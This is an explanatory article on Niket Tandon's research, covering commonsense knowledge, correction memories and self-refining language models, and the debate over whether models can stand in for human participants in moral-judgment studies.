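# Niket Tandon on moral judgment in language models and on models as stand-ins for human participants

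## Tandon's career and his work on common sense and correctable models

Niket Tandon is a computer scientist at Microsoft Research in Bangalore who works on correcting and guiding language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. He has also co-written several studies of these programs and human morality with the psychologists Danica Dillion and Kurt Gray. These include a 2023 paper on whether a language model could replace human participants in psychology experiments, and WorldValuesBench (2024), which tests how well models predict people's answers to an international survey of values. But he has spent most of his career on giving programs the everyday knowledge that people rarely spell out, and on correcting the mistakes the programs still make.

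Niket Tandon completed his doctorate in 2016 at the Max Planck Institute for Informatics in Germany, under Gerhard Weikum, according to his Microsoft Research staff biography. He then worked at the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle until late 2024, on the Aristo team, which built a program to pass school science exams. An older biography from the Allen Institute also lists posts at Yahoo, IBM and Microsoft Research in Redmond. He founded PQRS Research, which gives undergraduates from underrepresented institutes a chance to do research.

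A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next, which enables it to answer questions in words. The text that a user gives it is the prompt. A few-shot prompt is an instruction that includes a few solved examples, and the model tends to continue in the same pattern without any change to its parameters, the numbers set by training. In fine-tuning, developers change the parameters by training the model further on examples of a particular task. Fine-tuning a large model is expensive and can have unintended side effects, whereas anyone can edit a prompt. Much of Tandon's later research makes use of that difference.

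### Everyday facts and changing situations

People seldom write down that apples taste sweet or that a bicycle has wheels, so such facts are underrepresented in the text that programs learn from. A commonsense knowledge base stores them as short structured statements, each joining two terms by a named relation. An entry in WebChild, the knowledge base that came out of Tandon's thesis, might link "apple" (the fruit, not the company) to "sweet" through a taste relation. The extraction method started with reliable examples and recurring phrases in web text, then spread their labels to similar candidates, which helped separate usable facts from noise. Both biographies describe WebChild as the largest automatically extracted resource of its kind at the time. Others later used it in systems that answer questions about images. The *Niket Tandon* page in dblp, a computer science bibliography, lists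 publications that apply the same approach to other material, extracting part-whole relations from image tags and everyday activities from film scripts.

A store of fixed facts is of limited use for understanding a text in which things change, such as a recipe or a description of photosynthesis. The reader has to keep track of what each step does. If roots absorb water from the soil and the water then flows to the leaf, the reader must infer that the water has left the root. ProPara, a 2018 dataset by Bhavana Dalvi, Tandon and colleagues, tests whether a program can track such changes through the steps of a process. OpenPI, from 2020, extends the task to procedures on any subject. Li Zhang, Tandon and colleagues revised OpenPI in 2024 and judged the leading models at the time still far from competent at the task, although a list of the most important changes improved the models' answers on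 related tasks.

WIQA (2019) contains about 40,000 questions about what would happen if something in a process were different. For example, a paragraph on beach erosion might explain that wind raises waves, which strike the beach and carry sand away. The question is whether stormier weather would lead to more erosion, less, or make no difference. The paragraph may never mention storms, so a reader has to infer that storms bring stronger wind, which raises bigger waves that carry away more sand. The direction of the effect can also reverse along the way, since a sea wall that weakens the waves would reduce the loss. The best model in 2019 answered 73.8% of the questions correctly, compared with 96.3% for people, but that result predates GPT-3 and later models.

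### Corrections that outlast the conversation

GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, wrote fluent text but misread simple requests. When a user wanted a word similar to "good", it looked for a similar sound and offered "wood". Retraining a model of that size to correct one misreading is impractical, but without a fix the next user will meet the same error. In *MemPrompt*, Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2022) instead stored the correction outside the model.

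Their system has GPT-3 produce, along with its answer, a short restatement of the task, here "the homophone of good is", so a user who doesn't know the right answer can still see that the program has answered the wrong question. The user replies that "similar to" refers to meaning, and the system stores this reply in a table under the original question. Later someone asks for a word similar to "surprised". A search program compares the new question with the stored ones and, if the closest is similar enough, attaches the old correction to the new question. GPT-3 now answers "amazed", without any change to the model itself. Its few-shot prompt includes examples in which a clarification follows the question and the answer takes it into account, so the model has a pattern to continue.

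The share of tasks that GPT-3 restated correctly rose from 37% to 98% on questions about synonyms, homophones and other relations between words. That figure measures whether the model identified the task, which here correlated almost perfectly with whether its answer was right. The gain was smaller for unscrambling words, where the memory raised the score from 77% to 90%. A cruder method that pasted recent corrections into every prompt reached 91%, at about three times the cost.

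Two of the four tests in the paper concerned ethics. GPT-3 read a situation, such as someone turning on a blender at 3 a.m., named the moral consideration at stake and then judged the act. Scores rose from 48.3% to 60.0% when each correction named one of ten moral categories, and from 34.4% to 45.2% when the corrections were in free text. Finding the relevant correction was harder than with synonyms, because descriptions of similar moral cases can share almost no words. For example, faking a time sheet and telling one's parents that one is studying while at a party are both cases of lying to someone in authority. Ordinary text search raised the free-text score only to 38.5%. Reaching 45.2% required another model, trained to guess what sort of correction would apply.

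Naming the right consideration was also a weaker guide to the moral verdict than naming the right task had been to a synonym. The correlation between the consideration and the verdict was 0.36. Correlation, written *r*, is a number from -1 to 1 that measures how closely two sets of ratings rise and fall together. It does not measure whether the ratings are equal. If a model rated every act two points worse than people did, the correlation would still be 1.

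These experiments used a simulated user instead of real people. The simulated user supplied the dataset's own label as the correction, so every correction matched the verdict counted as correct. This shortcut is reasonable for synonyms, but for ethics it hides the problem, acknowledged by Madaan and colleagues, that people with different beliefs may store conflicting corrections and a malicious user may store a harmful one. The method has no way to decide whose correction to use.

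Shortly before, the same group had tried a version of the idea that required training a second model. Tandon, Madaan and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Repair*, started from an existing model that writes plans for everyday goals. Its plan for seeing an alligator at the zoo allowed driving and getting into the car in either order. A person pointed out in general terms that one gets in first, and the second model, the corrector, turned that advice into a specific edit of the plan. The group did not retrain the planning model, but they did train the corrector, on 843 examples from paid online workers.

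When given the right advice, the corrector produced exactly the expected edit 38% of the time, compared with 3.5% for a version that worked without advice. The abstract gives the gain as up to 30 points. Exact matching undercounts good edits. In a sample of 50 apparent failures, about half were acceptable edits that were worded differently or fixed the error another way. Tandon and colleagues estimate that around 70% of the corrector's edits were acceptable.

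The evidence on new inputs is weaker. The abstract reports an improvement of up to 7 points from remembered advice, while the detailed results show one of about 10, from 6.9% to 16.7%. The test used 72 plans that the researchers made by altering earlier ones, for instance by swapping a bus for a train, which is close to the best case for a system that relies on remembered advice. Irrelevant advice lowered the corrector's score to 3%, about the same as with no advice. Such a system therefore depends heavily on retrieving the right correction.

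### Models that criticise their own drafts

Human corrections are slow and expensive to collect, and two papers from 2023 proposed substitutes. In *RL4F*, Afra Feyza Akyürek, Tandon and colleagues trained a small model to criticize GPT-3's output. They used reinforcement learning, a form of training that strengthens whatever raises a score, and scored the critic on the quality of GPT-3's output after it received the criticism. They left GPT-3, which is more than 200 times larger than the critic, unchanged. The critic achieved relative gains of up to 10% over other automatic critics on measures of how closely the output resembled a reference text.

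Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Refine*, did without a separate critic altogether. One model writes a draft, criticises it and revises it. If $M$ is the model, $x$ the task and $\|$ the joining of pieces of text, the loop is:

$$y_0 = M(p_{\text{gen}} \,\|\, x)$$

$$fb_t = M(p_{\text{fb}} \,\|\, x \,\|\, y_t)$$

$$y_{t+1} = M(p_{\text{refine}} \,\|\, x \,\|\, y_0 \,\|\, fb_0 \,\|\, \dots \,\|\, y_t \,\|\, fb_t)$$

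Here $y_t$ is the draft at round $t$, $fb_t$ is the criticism of it, and each $p$ is a few-shot prompt for one step. The third line gives the model every earlier draft and criticism, so it is less likely to repeat a mistake. The loop stops after at most four rounds, or earlier if the criticism indicates that the draft is good enough.

In one example, a short program adds the numbers from 1 to $n$ in a loop. The criticism is that the loop is slow and could be replaced with the formula $n(n+1)/2$, which the revision uses. Specific criticism like this made a large difference when ChatGPT rewrote reviews to reverse their sentiment. ChatGPT scored 43.2 with specific criticism, 31.2 with generic criticism and 0 when it revised without any.

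Madaan and colleagues put the average improvement at about 20 points. The results for GPT-4 show how unevenly it falls:

| Task | GPT-4 alone | GPT-4 with Self-Refine |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue responses | 25.4 | 74.6 |
| Reversing the sentiment of a review | 3.8 | 36.2 |
| Using a long list of given concepts | 15.0 | 45.0 |
| Making code readable | 27.4 | 56.2 |
| Inventing acronyms | 30.4 | 56.0 |
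| Making code faster | 27.3 | 36.0 |
| School mathematics | 92.9 | 93.1 |

The average is hard to interpret because these rows use different units. The mathematics row is a percentage of problems solved. The two dialogue scores add up to 100 for every model tested, including GPT-4, which is consistent with judges choosing between the two versions. If so, a gap of 49 points means that the revised reply won about three times in four, which is a strong result but not the same as 49 more correct answers per hundred. GPT-4 also did some of the judging as a stand-in, meaning a language model whose answers researchers use in place of a human participant's. Its reported agreement with human judges ranged from 68% for acronyms to 82% for sentiment.

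Mathematics scores barely improved because the models, though they could revise well enough, were poor at noticing what needed revision. ChatGPT's criticism of its own solutions amounted to "everything looks good" in 94% of cases. When an outside source indicated which answers were wrong, the gain rose to more than 5 points. In a manual review of failures in mathematics and coding, the criticism had misplaced the error or proposed a bad fix in 94% of cases, and the model had misapplied a sound suggestion in only 6%.

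Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) made this point much more strongly in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*. They had models review their answers to reasoning questions without telling them which were wrong, and accuracy fell for every model on nearly every test. GPT-4 fell from 95.5% to 89.0% on school mathematics after two rounds of review. GPT-3.5 fell from 75.8% to 38.1% on commonsense questions after one round, because the request to find problems led it to abandon correct answers. Earlier studies had reported gains on the same tests, but they used the correct answers to decide when the model should stop revising.

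Huang and colleagues' criticism of Self-Refine itself concerns the task of writing text that uses a long list of given concepts. The original first prompt did not clearly require all of them, and the feedback step supplied the missing requirement. When Huang and colleagues added it to the first prompt, ChatGPT's first draft covered 81.8% of the concepts, compared with 67.0% for Self-Refine. Running the self-correction loop on that draft lowered coverage to 75.1%. So for that task at least, the measured gain came largely from a poor starting prompt. The objection does not apply to all of Self-Refine's other tasks, and Huang and colleagues allow that self-correction may help with style or safety, where a model can judge its own output more reliably.

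Later researchers took the warning about prompts seriously. The 2026 paper *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* still uses Self-Refine for comparison, but its experiments give the critic only generic instructions, because task-specific ones can inflate the score.

Newer models are better at correcting their own answers than those of 2023. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) tested five newer models without outside feedback and found gains on every benchmark when they pooled the models' results. The largest gain was on logic puzzles that require finding true-or-false values that satisfy a formula. Solutions to these puzzles are hard to find but easy to check. On them, a second pass removed about two thirds of the errors on average and turned a correct answer into a wrong one in at most 2.1% of cases, compared with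 up to 13.25% on harder reasoning and knowledge questions. Within one broad benchmark, gains also tended to be larger on the subtasks that were easier to check.

Claude Haiku 4.5, however, got worse at a word-association game, where it replaced its first clue about 99% of the time, whether the clue was good or bad. The strongest model, Gemini Pro, gained least, probably because it had less to fix. Small models still struggle with self-correction. *More Yap Less Meaning* (2026) reports that their accuracy falls when self-correction continues past some point, and *Beyond Output Critique* (2026) describes existing methods as brittle and suited mainly to large models that already reason well.

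The unqualified claim that models cannot correct their own reasoning is therefore out of date, but a model must still be able to tell a good answer from a bad one to do so. Stav and colleagues did not test open-ended writing. They also did not compare a second pass with a majority vote over several answers, a comparison Huang and colleagues had asked for. On this evidence, unaided self-correction looks unpromising for moral advice, which has no equivalent of the formula that a solution must satisfy.

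Tandon's current work returns to giving models a memory they can draw on. Microsoft Research describes it as customizing its AI assistants, which it calls copilots, with private data. KIAC's summary of a talk he gave in October 2025, *Building Language Models that Learn, Remember, and Reason like Experts* (2025), describes two lines of research. One continues his work on a memory of past corrections. The other concerns fields such as law, medicine and finance, where a general model's knowledge is incomplete and soon out of date. The usual remedy is to look up relevant documents and paste them into the prompt. Tandon discussed ways to put curated expert knowledge directly into the model instead, while respecting the privacy of the data.

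## The case for models as partial stand-ins, and the objections in principle

Psychologists often measure moral judgment by describing an act to many people, asking each how wrong it is, and averaging the answers. In *Can AI language models replace human participants?* (2023), Dillion, Tandon and colleagues asked whether a language model could supply that average instead.

Tandon and his colleagues took 464 short scenarios from five published papers that already had human ratings. Some describe offences, such as yelling at a server or stealing a parking space, and others good deeds, such as saving someone from an oncoming car. They gave OpenAI's GPT-3.5 (text-davinci-003) a few-shot prompt with 16 other scenarios from one of the papers, and it then rated the 464 from very immoral to very moral. Its ratings correlated with the average human ratings at r = 0.95.

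Dillion and colleagues initially doubted that a model could do this. Earlier models had reached 0.79, and only on the yes-or-no question of whether an act was immoral, which puts lying in the same class as murder. GPT-3.5 also outperformed Delphi, a model built for moral judgment. Checks for memorized items gave no sign that GPT-3.5 was simply reproducing ratings from its training text. Within the dataset that supplied the 16 examples, the correlation stayed above 0.93 across genders and age groups. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because if men and women rank acts in much the same order, a single set of ratings will correlate highly with both groups' ratings.

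Dillion and colleagues call the result "just one anecdote" and make no strong claim about how humanlike models are in general. They suggest that morality may be an easy case because moral judgments depend heavily on whether someone acted on purpose, caused damage and had a vulnerable victim, all of which a short scenario usually states explicitly. In *Social scientists look to AI models to study human behavior* (Axios, 2023), Gray wondered why one would ask people at all if GPT gave the same answers, but he also described it as "literally just an AI system and not the people" under study. Axios reported that the answers "correlated 95%" with human ones, which does not mean that they agreed on 95% of scenarios.

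### When a stand-in may serve

Nobody can observe a mind directly, so psychologists work from what people express. They can give people a questionnaire or a scenario, or collect what people write unprompted, such as social media posts. Dillion and colleagues add two methods that use a language model. Researchers can give the questionnaire to the model, as Dillion and colleagues did with GPT-3.5, or study large amounts of model-written text collected from many contexts.

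Drawing conclusions about human minds from a model's ratings takes more steps than drawing them from human participants' ratings. With GPT-3.5, a researcher has to reason from the rating back to the model, then to its training text, and then to the people who wrote that text, who are numerous but not representative. GPT-3.5 also has over 175 billion parameters, too many for anyone to tell from them why it gave a particular rating.

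Dillion and colleagues therefore limit the use of stand-ins by topic, task, research stage and sample. Stand-ins suit topics where obvious features of a situation drive people's answers, such as intention in moral judgment or a clear table of payoffs in an economic game. GPT-3.5 did worse where intuitions compete. Unlike people, it did not condemn coaches who rooted for the opposing team, and it judged killing enemies in war more harshly than people did. Dillion and colleagues guess that it may have trouble weighing team loyalty against sportsmanship, or harm against protecting one's comrades.

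Models suit tasks that people can do in words, since a model can't litter, gesture or join a crowd. It can answer hundreds of questions without getting bored, and Dillion and colleagues cite Self-Refine as a way to improve its answers.

They see a role for models before and after the main study. A psychologist might try out dozens of half-formed ideas on a model, test whether the items of a new questionnaire are consistent with one another, or look for corroboration after collecting the human data.

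The condition on samples is the most restrictive. Models should do best at general estimates for Western English speakers, who wrote most of the training text. They cannot represent peoples such as the Hadza of Tanzania, whose culture is missing from that text. Even within the United States, most models poorly represent people over 65 and the very religious, and GPT models lean towards the views of liberal, richer and more educated people. Dillion and colleagues also warn that each model can stand in for only one participant, because it tends to reduce many people's opinions to the most common one.

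They advise letting model data move prior beliefs only slightly. Suppose a psychologist thinks a hypothesis has a 50% chance of being true, and a model is 1.5 times as likely to produce the predicted result if the hypothesis is true as if it is false. Seeing that result should raise the psychologist's confidence to 60%. If the model is equally likely to produce the result either way, the result should not change the psychologist's confidence.

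### Supplementing people or replacing them

Harding, D'Alessandro and colleagues (2023), in *AI language models cannot replace human research participants*, reply that none of the proposed uses of models would replace participants. Generating hypotheses never required them. Piloting is partly meant to find questions that people misunderstand, and a program that processes text exceptionally well won't misunderstand the same ones. Models can corroborate human data only if someone has collected it. Dillion and colleagues had already written that models will probably never fully replace participants, so on this point the two papers' recommendations are closer than their titles suggest.

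Disagreement is greater over new scenarios. If a model gives a surprising answer to a scenario that nobody has put to people, some people might share the judgment, or the model might be responding to an odd detail of the prompt. Harding and colleagues argue that only further work with people can settle which. This is a serious limit, since psychologists would learn most from the surprising answers. Harding and colleagues accept that a model's answers can justify small updates of belief. If GPT-4 rates controlled forest burns as morally good, that gives a little reassurance that some people would too. But many sources of information justify small updates without counting as experimental data.

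Harding and colleagues also reject the hope that some future model will be accurate enough to replace human participants. Training text records past opinion, and moral opinion can change quickly, as American attitudes to LGBT issues did in the 2000s. Dillion and colleagues had not addressed change over time. But human ratings also become outdated, and psychologists still reuse them. The ratings in the 2023 comparison came from papers published between 2015 and 2022. It follows from the objection that some researchers must keep asking people, but not that every study must.

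### Narrow samples and misleading averages

Crockett and Messeri (2025), in *AI Surrogates and Illusions of Generalizability in Cognitive Science*, argue that psychology already relies too much on participants from Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic societies, and on tasks stripped of their everyday context. They expect stand-ins to entrench both habits while making the findings look more general than they are, whereas enthusiasts hope stand-ins will let psychologists study populations they rarely reach. Crockett (2026), in *Making Automation Work for Social Scientists*, adds that researchers may drift towards questions that automated tools can handle and mistake these for the full range of questions. Companies also keep their training data secret and alter their models without notice, which makes results hard to check or repeat.

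Dillion and colleagues had conceded that the training text is biased and that models are unsuitable for studying behaviour. They had not considered what happens to a field when many researchers each reasonably choose a cheaper method.

A published reply, *AI Tools Can Enhance, Not Threaten, Generalizability*, calls the critique "correct but incomplete". It distinguishes using models to replace participants from using them, with human validation throughout, to make research with diverse participants easier, for instance by lowering the cost of cross-cultural studies. The distinction is sensible, but the reply abandons the case for models as stand-ins and defends only the second use.

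*Beyond WEIRD* compares GPT-4's simulated participants with real ones in the United States, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. The simulated answers were on average reasonably similar to the human ones in all three countries, but the correlations tended to be weaker outside the United States. GPT-4 therefore seems to lose accuracy there rather than fail completely, although results from two Gulf states are weak evidence about societies that barely appear online.

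Lin (2024) groups the conceptual objections into six fallacies: equating text prediction with human intelligence, treating a model as the average human, mistaking agreement for explanation, treating software as a person, reducing people to identity labels, and substituting model data for human evidence. The paper, *Large language models as linguistic simulators and cognitive models in human research*, was published as *Six Fallacies in Substituting Large Language Models for Human Participants*.

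The objection most damaging to the 2023 proposal is the fallacy of the average human, the mistaken assumption that a model trained on millions of people's writing must average them. Developers fine-tune models to be more accurate and helpful than the average person. GPT-4 beat people at detecting irony and at the bat-and-ball problem, a puzzle with a tempting wrong answer, but did worse at recognizing social blunders. A psychologist who studies human error needs participants who make human errors, and better models will presumably make fewer. The objection is weaker for moral ratings, which have no answer key. But fine-tuning also makes models more neutral and agreeable, which could shift moral ratings too. Dillion and colleagues had noted only that models with and without such fine-tuning lean towards different groups.

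Agreement with people's answers is also weak evidence that a model reaches them the same way, just as a digital clock and a mechanical one show the same time by different means. Lin points to tests of whether someone understands that another person holds a false belief. Models matched people on the standard version but struggled after small changes to the story. Dillion and colleagues had conceded that nobody can be certain what goes on inside a model as it simulates a participant. The objection rules out using GPT-3.5 to explain how people reach moral judgments, but it matters much less for forecasting the average rating.

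Lin also objects to their talk of "machine minds" and to the claim that a model acts as a single participant, since one model can play a teenager or an expert on request. The second objection is partly about wording, because Lin also reports that models understate the variety within groups and tend to imitate an outsider's view when they play members of marginalized groups. Under either description, researchers can't treat a thousand answers from one model as a sample of a thousand people.

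### The argument from intractability

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) make the broadest objection in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*. They cite the 2023 paper as an example of replacing people with "decoys", systems that seem human only until someone tests them properly. They support this objection with a theorem that learning humanlike behaviour from data is intractable, meaning that the time and data needed grow so fast as situations become more complex that no real computer could do it.

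They imagine an engineer with perfect data: pairs of situations and human behaviours drawn from a distribution $D$. Let $B$ be the set of possible behaviours and $B_s$ those that a human might show in situation $s$. The engineer must find a program $A$, below some size limit, for which

$$\Pr_{s \sim D}\left[A(s) \in B_s\right] \ge \frac{|B_s|}{|B|} + \varepsilon(n)$$

The fraction is the chance of picking a humanlike behaviour at random, $n$ measures the complexity of situations, and $\varepsilon(n)$ is a small margin. The program therefore only has to do slightly better than chance, and the engineer only has to find such a program with modest probability.

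The proof uses a problem that theorists already know to be intractable. Someone receives labelled strings of bits and must determine whether a small, efficient program predicts the labels perfectly or no program of that size does noticeably better than chance. One of the two is guaranteed to be true. If the engineer had a fast learning method, one could run it on the strings and test the resulting program on fresh examples. A score noticeably above chance would show that a perfect program exists. That would solve the intractable problem quickly, so the fast learning method cannot exist.

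Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, found the gap in the argument. The proof concerns a method that works for any distribution a computer can efficiently sample, whereas an engineer needs one that works for human behaviour, which is highly structured. If the proof were applied to photographs instead of behaviour, it would imply that learning the categories of ImageNet, a standard image collection, is intractable, although programs learned them years ago. It would even rule out learning to tell bright images from dark ones.

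Guerzhoy is right, and the theorem as it stands does not support the conclusion. It shows that no efficient method can learn everything, which was already known. A repaired proof might still be possible, but it would have to rest on something special about human behaviour. Even then, it might not apply to the 2023 result, because van Rooij and colleagues allow that learning may be feasible for simple enough situations, and Dillion and colleagues claimed success only at predicting average ratings of short scenarios. The demand for harder tests does not depend on the theorem.

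### The strongest evidence since 2023

The best case for simulated participants now comes from experiments whose results could not have been in the model's training data. In *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments*, Ashokkumar and colleagues (2026) assembled 70 preregistered survey experiments on nationally representative American samples, with 469 effects and 119,330 participants. They had GPT-4 simulate how Americans would respond under each condition, then subtracted one condition's average from another's to predict each effect. This is a harder test than rating scenarios, because the model has to predict how much a change in wording or information changes people's responses.

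The predictions correlated strongly with the real effects and were about as accurate as the pooled forecasts of people. *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, an earlier version by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, reported a correlation of 0.85 on a slightly different set of effects. The correlation remained high for studies that were not public when GPT-4's training data ended, which largely addresses the concern that GPT-4 had memorized the results. In 15 much larger studies with 606 effects, the correlations were lower but still comparable to those of pooled expert forecasts.

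GPT-4 was much worse at predicting the size of effects. Steve Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology, notes in a commentary that its estimates were around twice the real ones. The headline correlation doesn't reflect this error, because doubling every prediction leaves a correlation unchanged. But a researcher who planned a study around a doubled estimate would recruit only about a quarter of the people required, since the sample needed to detect an effect is inversely proportional to the square of the effect's size. Bickley also reports that GPT-4's predictions combined with human forecasts were more accurate than either alone.

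*This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) reviews several other results that are strong in different ways. Park and colleagues interviewed about 1,000 people and built a simulation of each. The simulations predicted people's answers to a long-running American social survey 85% as accurately as the people reproduced their own answers two weeks later. Toubia and colleagues reached 88% by a similar measure on economic experiments. Both figures are for predictions about individuals, whereas the 2023 paper dealt only with averages, but each simulation first requires extensive data from the real person. Binz and colleagues fine-tuned a model called Centaur on data from psychology experiments and tested it on participants and whole experiments that were not in its training data.

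As a caution, the review also cites Cui and colleagues, who used models to simulate 156 published experiments and reproduced up to 81% of the main effects. But the models also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that had not been significant in people. These are the highest figures across models, and some of the human null results may be wrong. Taken at face value, though, they mean that a significant result from such a model is about as likely whether or not people show the effect, so it is barely evidence that they do. On sensitive topics such as race and gender, the rate of reproduced effects fell from 77% to 42%.

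### Correcting a model with human data

Most of these studies, including the 2023 one, rely on what Hullman and colleagues call heuristic validation. Researchers show that a model matches people in one setting and infer that it can stand in for them in a related one. That inference is safe only if the model has not trained on the relevant scenarios and its errors do not distort the quantity the researchers want to estimate.

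A model can predict responses with high accuracy and still bias a researcher's estimates. Suppose a model predicts donations $5 too high for one party's voters and $5 too low for the other's. If the two groups are the same size, the predicted average is exactly right, but the predicted gap between the parties is off by $10. In a simulation by Egami and colleagues, labels that were 90% accurate biased an estimate by roughly 30%, and the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time. A researcher can rule out such errors only by comparing the model with people on the specific question being studied.

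Statistical calibration builds that comparison into the estimate. Researchers put the question to a sample of people, have the model predict those same people's answers, and then have it predict the answers of a much larger number of simulated people from the same population. One common estimate of the population average is

$$\text{estimate} = \bar{H} - \lambda\,(\bar{P}_{\text{real}} - \bar{P}_{\text{sim}})$$

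Here $\bar{H}$ is the average of the human answers, $\bar{P}_{\text{real}}$ is the model's average prediction for the people who gave them, and $\bar{P}_{\text{sim}}$ is its average prediction for the simulated people. Say 100 people donate $20 on average, while the model predicts $26 for them and $24 for 10,000 simulated others. The model predicts too much, but the excess appears in both predicted averages and cancels. The remaining difference suggests that the 100 people are $2 more generous than the population, so with $\lambda = 1$ the estimate becomes $18. Researchers choose $\lambda$ to make the estimate as precise as possible. If the model is useless, $\lambda$ is near zero and the estimate stays close to the human average. In large samples the result is valid even if the model is badly biased, provided that the model did not train on the data and the real and simulated people come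 from the same population.

The gains so far are modest. Broska and colleagues added 100,000 model predictions to 10,000 human decisions in moral dilemmas. The combined data were at most as informative as 11,275 human decisions, so the predictions added about as much information as 1,275 more human decisions would have. Another team started from 100 human responses and gained up to 14%. Better models should help, but people often answer the same question differently on different days, which limits how predictable their answers are.

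Hullman and colleagues consider heuristic validation sufficient for exploratory research, such as pretesting a questionnaire, choosing among possible designs, or deciding which old findings most need repeating. Even in exploratory research, the risk of false leads is high when effects are small. In one set of simulated experiments, the model got the direction of 10 out of 12 effects right, and both misses were among the smaller effects. Confirmatory research, which tests a hypothesis fixed in advance or estimates the size of an effect, needs human data, with or without calibrated model predictions.

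Van Loon and Kanopka (2026), in *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data*, work out when different forms of calibration improve precision, and provide software for dividing a budget between recruiting people and generating predictions. The method is most attractive where each participant is expensive and a little extra precision matters, as in a trial of a health intervention. In an ordinary study, the number of people needed to measure the model's bias reliably may be enough to answer the research question without the model.

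## How closely model answers match people's moral judgments and values

The correlation of 0.95 between GPT-3.5's moral ratings and people's was based only on average ratings of scenarios that psychologists had already published. Researchers have since reworded the scenarios, measured the size of the models' errors and asked models to predict how people differ from one another. Models still rank ordinary acts much as people do, but they do considerably worse on these tests.

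### Small changes of wording

Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, suspected that GPT-3.5 had responded to familiar strings of words more than to their meaning. They changed a few words, sometimes a single letter, in each of 30 of the 2023 scenarios so that the meaning changed a great deal. A sample of 374 people in the United States rated either the original or the reworded versions, from -4 (extremely unethical) to 4 (extremely ethical). Four models rated both: GPT-3.5-Turbo, GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 70B and Centaur, which Binz and colleagues built from that Llama model.

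The models' ratings correlated with people's at 0.97 to 0.99 on the original wording, but at 0.46 to 0.64 on the reworded items. When the wording changed, people's ratings shifted by 2.20 points on average and GPT-4o-mini's by 0.42. Centaur's ratings shifted by 1.25 points, about as much as those of the Llama model it is built on, so the extra training on human answers made little difference here.

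| Act | Change of wording | People's average | GPT-4o-mini's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cutting off an elder's beard | "to shame him" becomes "to shave him" | -2.94 to 0.48 | -3.90 to -3.82 |
| Campaigning to free prisoners | wrongfully becomes rightfully convicted | 2.60 to -1.35 | 3.86 to 3.81 |
| Setting traps | stray cats become rats | -2.78 to 1.24 | -3.96 to -1.59 |
| Closing an elevator door on someone elderly | a neighbour becomes a mosquito | -2.36 to 1.22 | -3.47 to -3.28 |

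There are only thirty items, and some are very odd. The models are also old by now, and GPT-3.5-Turbo is not the same version as text-davinci-003, the version used in the 2023 study.

Dillion, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can Better Capture Human Judgments—With the Right Prompts*, which Tandon and Gray co-wrote, replied that the main problem was Schröder's reworded scenarios. People rated these as much more confusing than the originals and disagreed more about them. Dillion, Liu and colleagues also tested 72 new rewrites, which varied things like how much harm an act caused or whether the person intended it. A sample of 727 Americans found these much clearer. The correlation between models and people on the new rewrites ranged from 0.89 for GPT-3.5 to 0.95 for GPT-5 and Qwen-3-32B, compared with 0.97 to 0.98 on the original scenarios.

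This is good evidence that a model can rate a scenario it has never seen. It is a weaker answer to Schröder and colleagues, whose test was hard because it changed the meaning while keeping the wording nearly the same. The new rewrites changed both. On Schröder's own items, the models' errors were 1.08 points larger after rewording. Adjusting for confusion reduced that gap to 0.63, and also adjusting for human disagreement reduced it to 0.44, which is no longer statistically significant. But the 95% confidence interval runs from -0.21 to 1.08, so the data are compatible with no remaining gap or with one as large as the original. As Dillion and colleagues acknowledge, people may also disagree about a scenario because it is a hard moral case, and then adjusting for disagreement removes part of the failure it is supposed to explain.

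Confusion is also a poor explanation for the error on the item about prisoners, because that item is clear. About 187 people rated each version, enough to estimate the average to within about 0.4 points, and GPT-4o-mini's answer was off by more than five points. It is uncertain whether GPT-5 would still make this mistake, because the 1.08 figure pools four models from GPT-3.5 onwards. GPT-5 did predict well which scenarios people would find confusing (r = 0.81), which supports the 2023 suggestion that psychologists use models to try out their materials.

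Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' moral choices also shifted when the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" became "(A)" and "(B)", although the meaning stayed the same. Dillion and colleagues did not vary the format in this way and say that their results do not extend to such changes.

Another study that Tandon co-wrote suggests why a model might fail on an unusual sentence. In *On the Reliability of Large Language Models for Causal Discovery*, Feng, Qu, Tandon and colleagues (2025) used two models whose training text is public, so they could count how often that text mentioned a given cause and effect. The models recognized causal relations that appeared often in the text but generalized poorly to new or rare ones. The study did not involve moral ratings, so it supports Schröder's explanation only by analogy.

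An earlier paper by Rao, Jiang and colleagues (2023), again including Tandon, points the other way. *What Makes it Ok to Set a Fire?* presents a dataset of contexts that make an act more or less acceptable. For instance, lighting a fire is fine in a campsite's fire pit and much worse in a dry forest. They trained a small model on contexts written by GPT-3, filtered its output with a second model that had learned from human judgments, and repeated the process. This produced 1.2 million contexts and explanations for 115,000 acts, and human raters approved of the great majority of those they checked. Models can therefore write details that change a moral verdict, but that is a different skill from noticing such a detail in someone else's sentence when the rest of the sentence suggests the usual verdict.

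Whether a model responds as people do when a dilemma's circumstances change seems to be partly separate from whether it agrees with them on the original dilemma. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) compares how people and models respond to such changes. Some models that agreed poorly with people on the basic dilemma still shifted in the same direction as people did. A high score on unmodified scenarios is therefore an unreliable guide to how a model will handle variations, and most psychology experiments consist of variations.

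### Correlation and agreement

Suppose people rate five acts at -2, -1, 0, 1 and 2, and a model rates them at -4, -2, 0, 2 and 4. The correlation is exactly 1, yet the model is off by 1.2 points on average. If $\mu$ is the average of a set of ratings and $\sigma$ its standard deviation, a measure of spread, then for a model $m$ and human ratings $h$:

$$\text{mean squared error} = (\mu_m - \mu_h)^2 + (\sigma_m - \sigma_h)^2 + 2\sigma_m\sigma_h(1 - r)$$

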